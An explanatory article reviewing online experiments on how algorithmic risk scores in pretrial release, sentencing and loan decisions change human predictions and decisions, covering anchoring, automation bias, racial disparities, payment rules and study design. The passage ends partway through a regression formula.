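# Online experiments on how algorithmic predictions change human decisions in government

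## What do these experiments test, and why are they run online?

Governments in many countries give officials algorithmic predictions about individuals but leave the decisions to the officials. A judge may see an estimate of how likely a defendant is to miss trial, and a child-welfare worker may see an estimate of how likely a child is to end up in care. Since the late 2010s, researchers have used online experiments to test how such predictions affect human judgement. They recruit people over the internet, show them short descriptions of real or realistic cases, show some of them the algorithm's prediction too, and compare the answers.

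### One decision: release before trial

After an arrest in the United States, a court either holds the defendant in jail until the trial or releases them with an order to come back. Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, describe what the judge has to weigh. The case for jail is stronger when the defendant is more likely to miss the trial or commit a crime before it. The judge must weigh that risk against the defendant's liberty, the chance to prepare a proper defence, and the hardship that jail causes the defendant and the family. Researchers have also linked pretrial detention to longer prison sentences, sexual abuse and poorer job prospects. No formula determines how much each consideration should count, so two conscientious judges can agree on a defendant's risk and still disagree about release.

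A risk assessment addresses only one side of that balance. It uses a statistical model to estimate how likely a person is to have a specified bad outcome, here a missed court date or a new arrest. Most of these models are simple. According to a review by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, most tools in use are based on older statistical methods rather than machine learning. The Public Safety Assessment, a widely used pretrial tool, adds up points for nine factors.

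The tools are also only moderately accurate. The usual measure is the "area under the curve" (AUC), which is the chance that a tool gives a randomly chosen defendant who went on to fail a higher score than a randomly chosen defendant who did not. A coin toss would get 0.5 and a perfect tool 1. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a systematic review of six pretrial tools that found AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73, so the tools put roughly 27 to 36 of every hundred such pairs in the wrong order.

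Even an excellent tool would not automatically improve decisions, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a judge detains anyone whose risk she estimates to be above 40%. Without the tool, she estimates one defendant's risk at 50% and jails him. With the tool's estimate of 30%, which she believes, she releases him. This is the benefit that supporters of these tools have in mind. But seeing a risk percentage on every file might also make her more cautious, so that she now detains anyone above 25%. She would then still jail the same defendant, even though her estimate of his risk has improved, and she would also jail a defendant at 35% whom she would have released before.

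All of this research distinguishes between predictions and decisions. A prediction is a numerical estimate of someone's risk. A decision is a choice about that person, such as whether to release or detain them, and risk is one of several considerations. Perceived risk is the risk that the decision-maker believes the person carries, which may differ from the algorithm's prediction. Risk weighting is how strongly the decision-maker counts perceived risk against liberty or other aims. In the example, the tool corrected the judge's perceived risk but also shifted her risk weighting, and the second change cancelled the first. Green and Chen object that such a shift amounts to a change in public policy that no legislature has debated, though some people would welcome a more cautious judge.

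Two other terms describe how a score can affect the person who reads it. Anchoring occurs when a person's estimate shifts towards a number they saw first. For example, someone who would have guessed 20% sees a score of 60% and settles on 45%. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi list several experiments that found anchoring in professional judges as well as jurors. Automation bias is stronger, and means following an algorithm's advice despite other evidence that it is wrong. Moving towards the score does not prove either one, because doing so is sensible if the tool predicts better than the person does. An experimenter therefore needs to know how good the advice was before calling the response a bias.

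### Why the law relies on the person

Governments use algorithms in decisions other than pretrial release. Judges consult risk assessments at sentencing, child-welfare agencies use predictive models to choose which families to investigate, and welfare agencies use algorithms to determine who is eligible for benefits (Green, 2022, *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*). In nearly all of the contested uses, a human makes the final decision, and governments offer this as the main reassurance.

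Green collected 41 laws, bills, guidance documents, court rulings and manuals on human oversight of government algorithms and sorted them into three groups. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone. The best known is the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions "based solely on automated processing". Fourteen stress the official's discretion. For instance, Canada's directive on automated decisions requires a human to make the final decision when the likely impact is high. The other seven call for "meaningful" human input, but none defines the word.

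Courts have reasoned in the same way. In *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges at sentencing to consult COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending, as long as they used their own discretion about the score. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania defends its child-welfare screening tool on the similar ground that supervisors keep full discretion over which calls to investigate.

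Green objects that these policies assume people can catch an algorithm's errors, which nobody has shown. The documents appeal to rights and dignity but rarely cite evidence that oversight protects either. He argues that most of the existing evidence is discouraging. London police who checked the matches of a live facial recognition system believed them to be correct at three times the true rate. Judges in several American jurisdictions have erred the other way, overriding recommendations to release and detaining more people than the tool's designers expected. So overseers can fail by stepping in at the wrong moments as well as through automation bias, which is deferring too much to the algorithm.

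An evaluation in Allegheny County, which he cites, found that staff did override many of the tool's errors, so his general claim is weaker than his abstract suggests. This doesn't undermine his practical proposal that an agency should have to produce evidence that its form of oversight works before it adopts an algorithm. Experiments are the obvious way to get that evidence beforehand.

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems and mentions automation bias as a tendency that overseers should keep in mind. The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The delay gives Europe more time to gather evidence. The National Law Review reports that the duties will now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those in law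 enforcement. For high-risk AI inside products such as medical devices, they will start on 2 August 2028, a date that the Council of the EU had announced with the provisional agreement of May 2026.

### From law students to crowd workers

In 2014 the legal scholar Sonja Starr published a small experiment with 83 law students, which Green and Chen count among the early studies. Every student read about two men guilty of stealing $100,000 worth of jewellery and recommended a sentence for each, from nothing to twenty years. One was a married, middle-aged executive who had stolen from his own company's shops over a long period and used fakes to hide the thefts. The other was an unemployed 21-year-old with a drinking problem who had seen an open display case and taken what he could. Half the students also read a paragraph with a risk score for each man, "low" for the executive and "moderate-to-high"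 for the younger man.

Of the 43 students who saw no score, 17 gave the executive the longer sentence, 13 gave it to the younger man, and the rest treated them alike. Of the 40 who saw the scores, 8 gave the executive the longer sentence and 23 gave it to the younger man. Among those who saw the scores, the gap between the two sentences shifted by about 20 months against the younger man, compared with an average sentence of five years in the experiment.

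The result is striking because the score added only one paragraph, and every student already had the facts behind it. Starr took the result as a sign that the score had made some students care more about future crime and less about other reasons for punishment. That may be right, but Green and Chen point out that the students might instead have raised their estimate of the younger man's risk while giving risk the same weight as before. Either change could produce the same sentences, and the experiment recorded only sentences, so it cannot show which explanation is correct.

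A better-known experiment tested only predictions, not decisions. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, asked whether COMPAS predicts reoffending any better than people with little or no experience of criminal justice. Agencies had used COMPAS to assess more than a million offenders since 1998, according to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018). Dressel and Farid recruited 400 participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. Researchers call people recruited on such platforms crowd workers. Each participant read 50 short descriptions of real defendants (the cases) and predicted whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years.

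The participants were right 62% of the time and COMPAS 65%. Dressel and Farid also found that a simple formula with two inputs, age and number of previous convictions, did about as well as COMPAS, which uses 137.

Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the experiment and got nearly the same result, 64% for people and 65% for COMPAS. In the original study, participants learned after every answer whether they had been right, which gave them 50 rounds of training that judges don't get. About half of the defendants had reoffended. When Lin and colleagues instead asked about violent crime, for which only 11% of the defendants had a new arrest, COMPAS scored 89%. Participants scored 83% with feedback and 60% without it, even though the researchers had repeatedly told them how rare such arrests were.

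Someone who predicts that nobody will reoffend would also score 89%, so a fairer comparison is how well people and algorithms pick out the riskier defendants. In one dataset with fuller descriptions of each case, Lin and colleagues found that the half of defendants whom participants rated riskiest included 58% of the eventual reoffenders, where chance would give 50%. The half rated riskiest by an established assessment tool included 74%. So crowd workers match an algorithm under favourable conditions but do worse than one under conditions closer to a court's.

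However, no participant in either study saw the algorithm's prediction. Both studies compared people's predictions with the algorithm's, whereas a judge in court can see the algorithm's score. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi insist on separating the question of whether a tool outperforms judges from the question of whether its advice helps them, since a tool can do the first without the second.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe two experiments from 2019 that showed participants the algorithm's prediction before asking for their final answer. In one, Nina Grgić-Hlača and colleagues found that participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing the algorithm's advice. In the other, Green and Chen found that participants with the advice predicted more accurately than participants without it, but clearly less accurately than the algorithm alone. Both experiments studied predictions.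 Green and Chen's 2021 experiment collected decisions as well, to distinguish changes in how participants perceived risk from changes in how much weight they gave it.

### What the internet offers, and what it leaves out

The main attraction of these experiments is that the researcher can randomly assign participants to see the risk assessment (the treatment group) or not (the control group). With enough people, the two groups will be much alike in age, politics, how severe they tend to be and everything else, so a clear difference in their answers must come from the risk assessment. Comparing a court before and after it adopts a tool seldom allows that inference, because other things change at the same time.

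Researchers could randomly assign judges too, but judges are few and busy. Online, researchers can recruit many people quickly. Green and Chen signed up 2,685 in two weeks of May 2020. Large samples matter because the effects can be small, and a study with 83 participants will miss most small effects or badly misjudge their size.

Experiments can also produce information that courts do not keep. Court files contain the risk score and the ruling, but not the judge's own estimate of the defendant's risk. In an experiment, researchers can ask participants for their estimates. Courts also can't observe whether a jailed defendant would have returned for trial, which statisticians call the selective labels problem. Green and Chen avoided this problem by drawing their pretrial cases from records of defendants whom courts had released, so the true outcome was available for every case. But this excluded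 the defendants who most alarmed real judges.

Green and Chen's strongest argument for experiments with lay people is that they can be run before an agency adopts a tool, while it can still change the design or drop it. They concede that evidence from working courts is the gold standard, but it describes systems that have been running for years, and by the time it reveals a failure, the tool has already affected many people. They see trials with lay people as a first stage, to be followed by experiments with officials. Some failures will appear only in practice, so a good result at this first stage is not enough to justify using a tool.

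The drawback of these experiments is that the stakes are not real. Nobody goes to jail or loses a benefit, and participants will never read in the news about a defendant they released. Researchers can partly compensate by paying for accurate predictions, but they can't do the same for decisions, because a choice between liberty and safety has no correct answer to reward. It is also hard to tell whether a score would affect decisions more or less if the stakes were real. A judge who fears a scandal may already weigh risk more heavily than a crowd worker would, and so have less room to become more cautious when she sees a score. Or the score may affect her more, because it can help her justify a release and makes releasing a "high-risk" defendant harder to defend.

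The information is also unrealistic. Participants read a short, orderly description in which every fact is relevant to risk. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that judges face police reports, victims' statements, lawyers' arguments and the defendant's manner in the courtroom, much of it irrelevant or contradictory. A risk score might influence judges less because they have so many other signals to consider, or more because they welcome one clear number.

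Green and Chen accept that their results do not describe experts making real decisions, but argue that judges show many of the same cognitive and racial biases as lay people, and that participants in earlier experiments of this kind behaved in ways that closely matched judges using real risk assessments. Both points make it plausible that an effect found online would run in the same direction in court, but they give much less reason to expect it to be the same size.

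## What do participants see, and what are they asked to do?

The size of an effect measured online depends partly on how researchers design the task. They choose the cases, how much to reveal about each one, what the algorithm's advice looks like, when it appears, and how participants can earn a bonus. Much of the evidence on these choices comes from experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk published between 2018 and 2021.

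### Describing the cases

Researchers usually start from official records, because they need to know what each person went on to do. For *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) used a US Department of Justice dataset on felony defendants in 40 large counties between 1990 and 2009. They kept the 47,141 black and white adults whom courts had released before trial. Of these, 29.8% missed court or had a new arrest, which the researchers called a violation. They trained a model to predict violations from five facts: the defendant's age, type of offence, number of earlier arrests, number of earlier convictions, and whether the defendant had missed court before. Its AUC was 0.67, about average for the tools that courts use.

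Participants read a short paragraph with the same five facts plus race and gender. To protect privacy, Green and Chen could show only defendants whose displayed facts matched those of at least two other people in the file. This rule removes unusual defendants, the ones about whom a human reader might notice something the algorithm misses.

Lin and colleagues tested whether longer profiles help people make better predictions. Some participants saw five facts about each defendant, and others saw those five plus ten more, on matters such as work, education and drinking. The extra facts barely improved the participants' predictions, but they made a statistical model better at ranking defendants by risk. Short profiles therefore make people look better against an algorithm than longer profiles do. Even the long profiles were much tidier than a court file.

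The results also depend on whether participants or the algorithm have more information. In *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions and its Analysis*, Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021) gave their algorithm everything that participants saw, plus further details of each offender's record. As they expected, participants did not outperform it. Judges often know things that an algorithm does not, so this kind of experiment cannot settle whether judges can improve on its predictions.

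### Paying for honest estimates

A fixed fee gives participants no financial reason to think hard, so most researchers add a bonus for accuracy. Green and Chen paid everyone $2 plus up to 8 cents a case, based on the Brier score. This is the squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, where a violation counts as 1 and no violation as 0. They subtracted it from 1, so that higher is better, and multiplied the result by 8 cents. Suppose one participant puts a defendant's risk at 30% and another puts it at 80%:

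| Estimate | Pay if the defendant violates | Pay if the defendant does not | Average pay if the true risk is 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 8 × (1 − 0.7²) = 4.08 cents | 8 × (1 − 0.3²) = 7.28 cents | 6.32 cents |
| 80% | 8 × (1 − 0.2²) = 7.68 cents | 8 × (1 − 0.8²) = 2.88 cents | 4.32 cents |

Researchers like the rule because someone who believes the risk is 30% earns the most, on average, by saying 30%. But the penalty for small errors is very light. Saying 40% instead costs that person an average of 0.08 of a cent per case, or 2 cents over the 25 cases each participant judged.

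An answer that ignores the cases also scores well under the rule. Anyone who answered 30% every time would have averaged 0.791, because 29.8% of the defendants in the sample violated. Participants averaged 0.756 without the algorithm's advice and 0.786 with it, while the algorithm alone scored 0.807. The advice helped, but perhaps mostly by bringing people's estimates to about the right level, and less by helping them tell risky defendants from safe ones. The average scores don't distinguish between these two effects.

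Payment doesn't guarantee attention. Fogliato and colleagues offered participants up to 20 cents a case, but the median time spent on an assessment was only ten seconds.

### Showing the defendant's race

Green and Chen included race in the profiles because they wanted to know whether people use the same advice differently for black and white defendants, and because judges also see a defendant's race. In June 2018 they recruited 601 crowd workers and kept the 554 who passed their checks for attention and understanding. A control group of 250 saw only the profiles, and the other 304 also saw the algorithm's percentage. Each participant rated 25 defendants from the same pool of 500, on a scale with steps of ten percentage points.

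Because both groups judged the same pool, Green and Chen could calculate how far the advice moved the average estimate for each defendant. They divided the difference between the two groups' estimates by the difference between the algorithm's estimate and the control group's:

influence = (estimate with advice − estimate without) ÷ (algorithm's estimate − estimate without)

If the control group estimates 30%, the algorithm predicts 50%, and the group that sees the prediction estimates 42%, the influence is (42 − 30) ÷ (50 − 30), or 0.6. The actual average was 0.61, so participants gave the algorithm somewhat more weight than their own judgement.

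The algorithm's influence was almost the same for black and white defendants when its estimate was lower than the control group's, but when its estimate was higher, its influence was 0.68 for black defendants and 0.54 for white defendants. Participants also went above the algorithm's estimate more often for black defendants (30% of predictions) than for white defendants (22%). Green and Chen call this pattern "disparate interactions".

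The gap is smaller than the ratio suggests. Where the algorithm raised participants' estimates, it did so by an average of 7.7 points for black defendants and 6.4 for white ones. Once Green and Chen accounted for age, offence and criminal record, the defendant's race no longer predicted whether participants went above or below the algorithm's prediction. Participants had reacted to earlier arrests and convictions that the algorithm had already counted, and black defendants in the sample had more of them. Hiding race from the profile would not stop this double counting. Race still mattered for the influence measure, though, after similar adjustments.

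### Real scores and altered scores

Researchers can show participants an algorithm's real output, which is the fairer test of whether the tool helps, or alter the output to test how far people will follow the tool when it is wrong. Vaccaro and Waldo did both in their 2019 work on anchoring, which Fogliato and colleagues compare with their own.

In one experiment, 225 crowd workers each predicted whether the same 40 defendants from Broward County, Florida, would reoffend. A third of them saw only the defendants' profiles, and a third also saw each defendant's COMPAS score. The remaining third saw the profiles and scores with a warning that some studies had questioned whether COMPAS is fair to minority offenders. The warning was modelled on the one that the Wisconsin court required in *Loomis*. Participants were right 54.2% of the time without the score, 51.0% with it, and 53.5% with the score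 and the warning. None of these differences was statistically significant, although COMPAS itself was right 65% of the time.

In their second experiment, Vaccaro and Waldo used the same defendants but lowered every COMPAS score by three points for one group of participants and raised it by three points for another, within the limits of a ten-point scale. Participants then gave their own risk scores, which averaged 3.88 in the group shown lowered scores and 5.96 in the group shown raised scores. The COMPAS scores shown to the two groups differed by at most six points, so the difference between the groups' average answers was at least a third as large.

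Vaccaro and Waldo call this anchoring, but the label is debatable. In an anchoring experiment cited by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, Birte Englich and colleagues had judges roll loaded dice before sentencing a shoplifter. Judges who rolled a high number gave an average sentence of eight months, compared with five for those who rolled a low number. A dice roll has no bearing on the right sentence, so any influence it has is a mistake. A COMPAS score does contain information, and participants could not know that someone had tampered with it, so moving towards it was reasonable. Vaccaro and Waldo's experiment still shows that a faulty score can sway people's judgments, which is a problem for anyone who relies on them to catch the fault.

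### Advice at once, or after a first estimate

If seeing a number first distorts judgement, an obvious remedy is to ask people for their own estimate before showing them the algorithm's. In March 2019, Green and Chen, in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, tested this along with other ways of presenting the advice. They recruited 1,156 participants to judge defendants and 732 to judge loan applicants, using real loans from the company Lending Club. Each participant judged 40 cases in one of six versions of the task:

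- the profile with no advice
- the profile with the algorithm's percentage
- the same, with the algorithm's percentage already filled in as the answer, which participants could change
- the profile alone for a first estimate, then the percentage and a chance to revise
- the percentage with a list of the facts that had pushed it up or down
- the percentage, followed after each answer by the true outcome

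Filling in the answer and explaining the percentage made no clear difference compared with only showing the percentage. The other versions produced these average scores, on the same 0 to 1 scale. The last row is calculated from the share of bad outcomes in each sample.

| | Defendants | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| Percentage shown at once | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| Percentage shown after a first estimate | 0.782 | 0.813 |
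| Percentage shown, then the true outcome | 0.751 | 0.779 |
| Algorithm alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |
| An answer of 30% for every case | 0.781 | 0.806 |

Asking participants for their own estimate before showing them the algorithm's percentage gave the best human results in both settings, but the advantage over showing the percentage immediately was about 0.01. The p-values were 0.041 and 0.019, which is weak evidence when researchers make this many comparisons. Part of the gain came from practice, since these participants' first estimates were already better than the estimates of people who never saw advice (0.772 against 0.750 for defendants). They had apparently learned from the algorithm's answers to earlier cases, and the general level of risk is the easiest thing to learn that way.

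Fogliato and colleagues tested the order of advice more directly. They took their cases from 117,464 people sentenced in Pennsylvania, 41.9% of whom were arrested again within three years. Of the 1,438 crowd workers who tried the survey, about 900 failed a check on whether they were reading the descriptions, and 531 remained in the analysis. Each participant began with 14 practice cases and learned the outcome after every one. For the next 25 cases, they saw the algorithm's percentage but not the outcomes. About half saw the percentage together with the profile, and the rest saw it only after giving their own estimate, which they could then revise.

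People who saw the algorithm's percentage at once gave estimates that differed from it by 16.1 points on average, compared with 13.3 points for people who made their own estimate before seeing it. Anchoring should have had the opposite effect. The two groups were about equally accurate in predicting who would be rearrested, at 57.4% and 57.6%.

Fogliato and colleagues suggest that people who have already given their own view feel free to accept the algorithm's, while people who see it at once want to show that they are not just copying, but they did not test this. People may also think they are expected to change their answer when they are asked for it again right after seeing a number. Either way, the result is evidence against using a first estimate to prevent people from relying too much on the algorithm, since giving one may make them rely on it more.

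### Three standards for using advice

Green and Chen judged the versions of their task against three standards. The algorithm's advice should make participants' predictions more accurate. Participants should be able to tell how good their own and the algorithm's predictions are, and rely on the algorithm accordingly. They should also use the advice in the same way regardless of the race or gender of the person they are making a prediction about.

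Every version with advice met the accuracy standard except the one that revealed outcomes, which did not reliably improve accuracy in the defendant cases. No version met the other two standards. More confident participants were never more accurate, and in the loan cases they were sometimes less accurate. In no version did participants rate the algorithm as more accurate when it had been more accurate on the cases they saw. They relied more on its better predictions than on its worse ones in only one version, the one that explained the algorithm's percentages for loans.

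Green and Chen conclude that people are unlikely to notice an algorithm's errors, but their test is harsh. They graded each prediction by what later happened. If the algorithm gives ten defendants a 30% risk and three of them violate, its estimate was exactly right, yet the predictions for those three are graded as poor, even though nobody could have identified them beforehand. In most versions, participants never learned the outcomes, so they had little basis for judging the algorithm's accuracy when asked. A fairer test would include planted errors that a careful reader could spot, such as a score that clearly fails to reflect a fact in the profile.

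Green and Chen found a racial gap in every version with advice, though it was not always statistically significant on both of their measures. When participants saw the percentage immediately and it was higher than people's unaided estimates, its influence was 0.50 for black defendants and 0.12 for white ones. Asking participants for their own estimate first cut that gap from 0.38 to 0.07. Some of this drop may reflect a change in measurement, because in that version Green and Chen compared each answer with the participant's own first estimate rather than with another group's average. But the racial difference in participants' departures from the algorithm's percentage also shrank, from 2.3 points to 0.6, and that measure does not depend on the first estimate.

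Fogliato and colleagues looked for the same unequal response and did not find it. Their algorithm used race as an input, which Green and Chen's did not, and their participants had practised with feedback. Either difference might explain the different result, and so might the change of state and sample. Whether people use advice unequally is therefore unsettled and needs testing in each new setting. The effect could also be stronger in court, where judges see defendants' names and faces as well as the word for their race.

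### Telling participants the outcome

Some researchers tell participants the outcome after every case. This teaches participants how common the outcome is, which people otherwise judge badly. When Lin and colleagues tested predictions of violent crime, feedback made a large difference to accuracy, and participants without it greatly overestimated the risk. The accuracy figure for participants with feedback also covers only each person's last ten answers, after 40 rounds of practice.

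Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that lay people probably did well in Dressel and Farid's original experiment because of such feedback. For that task, the conclusion looks too strong. When Lin and colleagues repeated it without feedback, participants still got 62% right, only two percentage points less than with it. Feedback matters much more when the outcome is rare, but about half of those defendants had reoffended, so people who assume that reoffending is common were roughly right.

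In Green and Chen's experiment with six versions, participants who learned the outcomes did worse than those who saw only the algorithm's percentage. For the first defendant, 42.9% of them gave exactly the algorithm's estimate. After they had seen one outcome, that share dropped to an average of 26.4%. Many moved their estimates towards 0% or 100%, apparently because they began to imitate the outcomes, which were each a yes or no.

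The two results are compatible because the researchers scored answers differently. Suppose a defendant's true risk of reoffending is 30%. A participant who says 30% and one who says 0% are both predicting that he will not reoffend, and both will be right 70% of the time. Lin and colleagues count the two answers as equally accurate, but on Green and Chen's scale the first averages 0.79 and the second 0.70. Feedback can therefore teach people which side of 50% to choose while making their percentages worse. Green and Chen's participants also lost accuracy by drifting away from an algorithm's predictions, which Lin and colleagues' participants did not have.

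### A percentage or a yes-or-no answer

Some researchers, including Lin and colleagues, ask for a percentage and count anything above 50% as a prediction of rearrest. Fogliato and colleagues asked for both a percentage and a yes-or-no prediction about every offender, and found that this conversion misrepresents people's yes-or-no predictions. When participants put the risk between 40% and 49%, they still predicted a rearrest 44% of the time. Across all estimates below 50%, they did so in about a quarter of cases. Only 172 of the 531 participants always said yes above 50% and no below it.

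This behaviour cost them money. Fogliato and colleagues paid for correct yes-or-no answers in 12 of the 25 cases with advice, so participants would earn the most in those cases by saying yes only when the risk was above 50%. Participants may have found percentages hard to use, or answered carelessly, since the mismatch was more common among the quickest answers. Or they may have thought that missing a future offender was worse than wrongly suspecting someone. In that case, their yes-or-no answers reflected both a prediction and a judgement about which error matters more.

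The choice of question also changes how influential an algorithm appears. Participants who gave a first estimate moved 37% of the way towards the algorithm's percentage on average, but they changed their yes-or-no answer in only 10.2% of cases. Their agreement with the algorithm's implied yes or no rose from 61.7% to 65.4%, so roughly a third of the changes went against the algorithm. This may be why Vaccaro and Waldo's scores could move people's ratings so far when COMPAS had not improved the accuracy of yes-or-no predictions.

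The form of the advice may also affect how participants respond to it. Fogliato and colleagues showed only a percentage, whereas Grgić-Hlača and colleagues had shown a yes or no. Participants who changed their minds followed the advice more often in the yes-or-no experiment, and Fogliato and colleagues attribute this difference to the format. The two experiments also differed in other ways, so a proper test would show the same cases with both kinds of advice.

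Participants give a percentage or a yes-or-no prediction, whereas courts make decisions, such as what sentence to impose. The Pennsylvania records include the judges' sentences, so Fogliato and colleagues could compare them with participants' predictions. Judges sent 68% of people convicted of drug felonies to jail or prison, but only 21% of those convicted of drug misdemeanours, although the two groups had almost the same rate of rearrest (47% and 45%). Participants predicted rearrest for 66% of the first group and 59% of the second. The judges were responding largely to the seriousness of the crime, which has little to do with risk. Fogliato and colleagues therefore warn that even if an algorithm changed judges' predictions in the same way as participants', its effect on sentences would still be unknown.

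## How can a study separate a change in predictions from a change in decisions?

Suppose 42% of participants would detain a defendant after reading his profile, and 56% would after also seeing a risk score. The score has changed their decisions, but we can't tell from these percentages alone whether it changed how risky they thought he was, how much weight they gave to risk, or both.

Starr's experiment with law students did not separate a change in predictions from a change in decisions, and Green and Chen point out that a later experiment with 340 judges didn't either. When those judges saw a risk assessment, they became more likely to lock up a poor defendant and less likely to lock up a well-off one, but the researchers looked only at the judges' sentences, not their predictions.

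### A decision in two steps

Green and Chen's 2021 experiment assumes that an official first predicts the risk and then weighs it against other considerations to reach a decision. Green and Chen based this assumption on how court rulings and policy documents describe the use of risk assessments. Real judges may not think in this order, and some may decide first and then settle on a risk estimate that fits the decision.

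A risk score could change how a judge predicts risk, how she weighs risk when making a decision, or both. Supporters of risk assessments generally assume that scores improve her predictions without changing how she weighs risk. Green and Chen expected scores to change both. They ruled out a change in weighing alone because earlier experiments, including their own, had already found that scores change predictions.

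The supporters assume that two defendants with the same perceived risk have the same chance of detention whether or not the decision-maker saw a score. Social scientists in many fields test similar claims when they suspect that a treatment affects an outcome only through one intermediate variable. *Testing Mechanisms* (2024) calls the strict version of such a claim the "sharp null", meaning that once the intermediate variable is fixed, the treatment makes no further difference to anyone's outcome. Here the treatment is the score, the intermediate variable is perceived risk, and the outcome is the decision. To test the claim, a researcher therefore has to measure perceived risk both with and without the score.

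### Why different people predict and decide

Green and Chen chose not to ask participants for both a percentage estimate of a defendant's risk and a decision about that defendant, because asking for the estimate might change the decision. They accept that asking for both would give the most accurate measure of perceived risk for each decision. But the control group should show how people decide when nobody has drawn their attention to a risk percentage. If the question made the control group weigh risk as heavily as the score makes the treatment group weigh it, the two groups would look alike, and the researchers would wrongly conclude that the score had no effect on how people weigh risk.

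An old experiment on juries suggests that asking people for a prediction first can change their decision. Simon and Mahan (1971), in *Quantifying Burdens of Proof*, played a recording of a homicide trial to 69 people on jury duty in Illinois and 88 sociology students. Half gave a verdict and then estimated the probability that the defendant had done it. The other half estimated the probability first. Among the jurors, 51% of those who began with a verdict said "guilty", compared with 38% of those who began with a probability. Among the students, the figures were 20% and 9%.

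Each of these groups had 32 to 44 people, so chance could explain either difference on its own, although both are in the same direction. Simon and Mahan had not expected the result and thought estimating a probability had made people more cautious about convicting. When the decision is about release, caution might instead lead to more detention. A shift in either direction would spoil the comparison, because the control group would no longer show how people decide without being prompted to think about a number.

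Economists have looked for the same problem in experiments with games, where they often ask players what they expect an opponent to do. *Nondistortionary belief elicitation* (Pęski and Stewart, 2025) cites an experiment by Rutström and Wilcox in which paying players to state their beliefs changed how they played, possibly because the question made them think differently. Other experimenters found no such change.

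Pęski and Stewart focus mainly on a different distortion, which comes from the payment. Suppose a student earns one bonus for answering a multiple-choice question correctly and another for accurately judging how likely her answer is to be right. If she doesn't know which answer is correct but knows that one is absurd, she may earn more by choosing the absurd one and then confidently reporting that it is wrong. A researcher could keep the second question secret until the student has answered the first, but Pęski and Stewart doubt that this works when people make many choices in a row.

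A pretrial experiment could have a similar flaw if researchers paid only for predictions about defendants whom the participant released, since a court would observe only those outcomes. Under the Brier rule described earlier, an extra prediction can raise the bonus but never lower it, so participants would have a reason to release more people. Green and Chen avoided this problem because their records contain the outcome for every defendant, so their reason for not asking the same person both questions concerned attention rather than payment.

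Instead, they asked some participants for predictions and others for decisions. *Disentangling Causal Mechanisms in Conjoint Experiments Using Mediation* (Aklin, Goplerud and colleagues, 2026) uses the same solution to study voting. American voters who learn that a candidate is black may respond to race itself, or they may infer that the candidate is a Democrat and respond to that. The researchers asked one group to guess each candidate's party and another to choose between candidates. They found that much of the effect of race came from what voters inferred about party, whereas voters valued political experience mostly for its own sake.

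Aklin and colleagues also assign each candidate's party at random and show it to the people who choose. Green and Chen's design has no equivalent step, and adding one would be hard because the most direct way to set the risk a participant perceives is to tell them a percentage, which amounts to showing them a score.

### Two settings and four groups

Green and Chen ran their experiment in two settings. The final analysis included 1,040 participants who judged criminal defendants awaiting trial and 1,100 who judged applications for government home improvement loans. The US government offers these loans to people on low incomes who cannot get affordable credit from a bank. An official deciding on an application must weigh the risk of default against aims such as equity and neighbourhood stability.

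The loan setting is partly invented. Green and Chen knew of no government that uses risk assessments for these loans, and they again took their cases from Lending Club. The applicants whom participants judged had an average income of about $93,000, although the programme is meant for poorer households. Participants may therefore have given equity less weight than they would have with needier applicants.

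Green and Chen trained a statistical model on past cases for each setting. The pretrial model used the same five facts as the one in *Disparate Interactions* and had the same AUC, 0.67. The loan model used seven facts, including the applicant's income and credit score and the loan's size and interest rate, and had an AUC of 0.69. They then drew 300 cases for each setting from records they had kept out of training.

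Within each setting, they randomly assigned half the participants to see the model's percentage. They also randomly assigned a quarter of the participants to make predictions and the rest to make decisions, which produced four groups:

| | No score | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
| Predict (25%) | Perceived risk without the score | Perceived risk with the score |
| Decide (75%) | Decisions without the score | Decisions with the score |

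All four groups judged cases drawn from the same set of 300. People in the prediction groups each judged 40 cases on a scale from 0% to 100%, in steps of ten points, and could earn up to $1 for accuracy on top of a $3 fee. People in the decision groups each judged 30 cases, choosing whether to release or detain a defendant or whether to approve or reject a loan, and earned only the fee. Everyone first read a tutorial that described both the risk and the competing aims. The score was only a percentage, with no recommended decision.

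Green and Chen linked the two tasks by averaging the predictions about each case, separately for participants who saw a risk score and those who didn't. For example, if predictions of a defendant's risk averaged 35% without the score and 28% with it, they used 35% as the perceived risk for all decisions about that defendant made without the score and 28% for those made with it. Each average came from about 18 predictions. The method works only if the people who decide perceive roughly the same risk, on average, as the people who predict.

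### Working through the pretrial result

Because every decision had a perceived risk attached, Green and Chen could compare decisions at the same level of risk. They used a logistic regression to estimate how the chance of detention rises with perceived risk, because they had no reason to expect everyone to release defendants below some percentage and detain those above it. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) notes that Fogliato and colleagues' participants had followed no such fixed rule, and people also differ in how much risk they will accept.

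This kind of regression works with odds. The odds of detention are the chance of detention divided by the chance of release, so a 75% chance means odds of 3. Taking the natural logarithm of the odds gives the log-odds, which are zero at a 50% chance, negative below it and positive above it. In words, Green and Chen let the log-odds of detention depend on perceived risk, on whether the participant saw the score, and on the combination of the two. In symbols, the result was

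log-odds of detention = −2.74 + 0.60r − 1.14S + 0.27(r × S)

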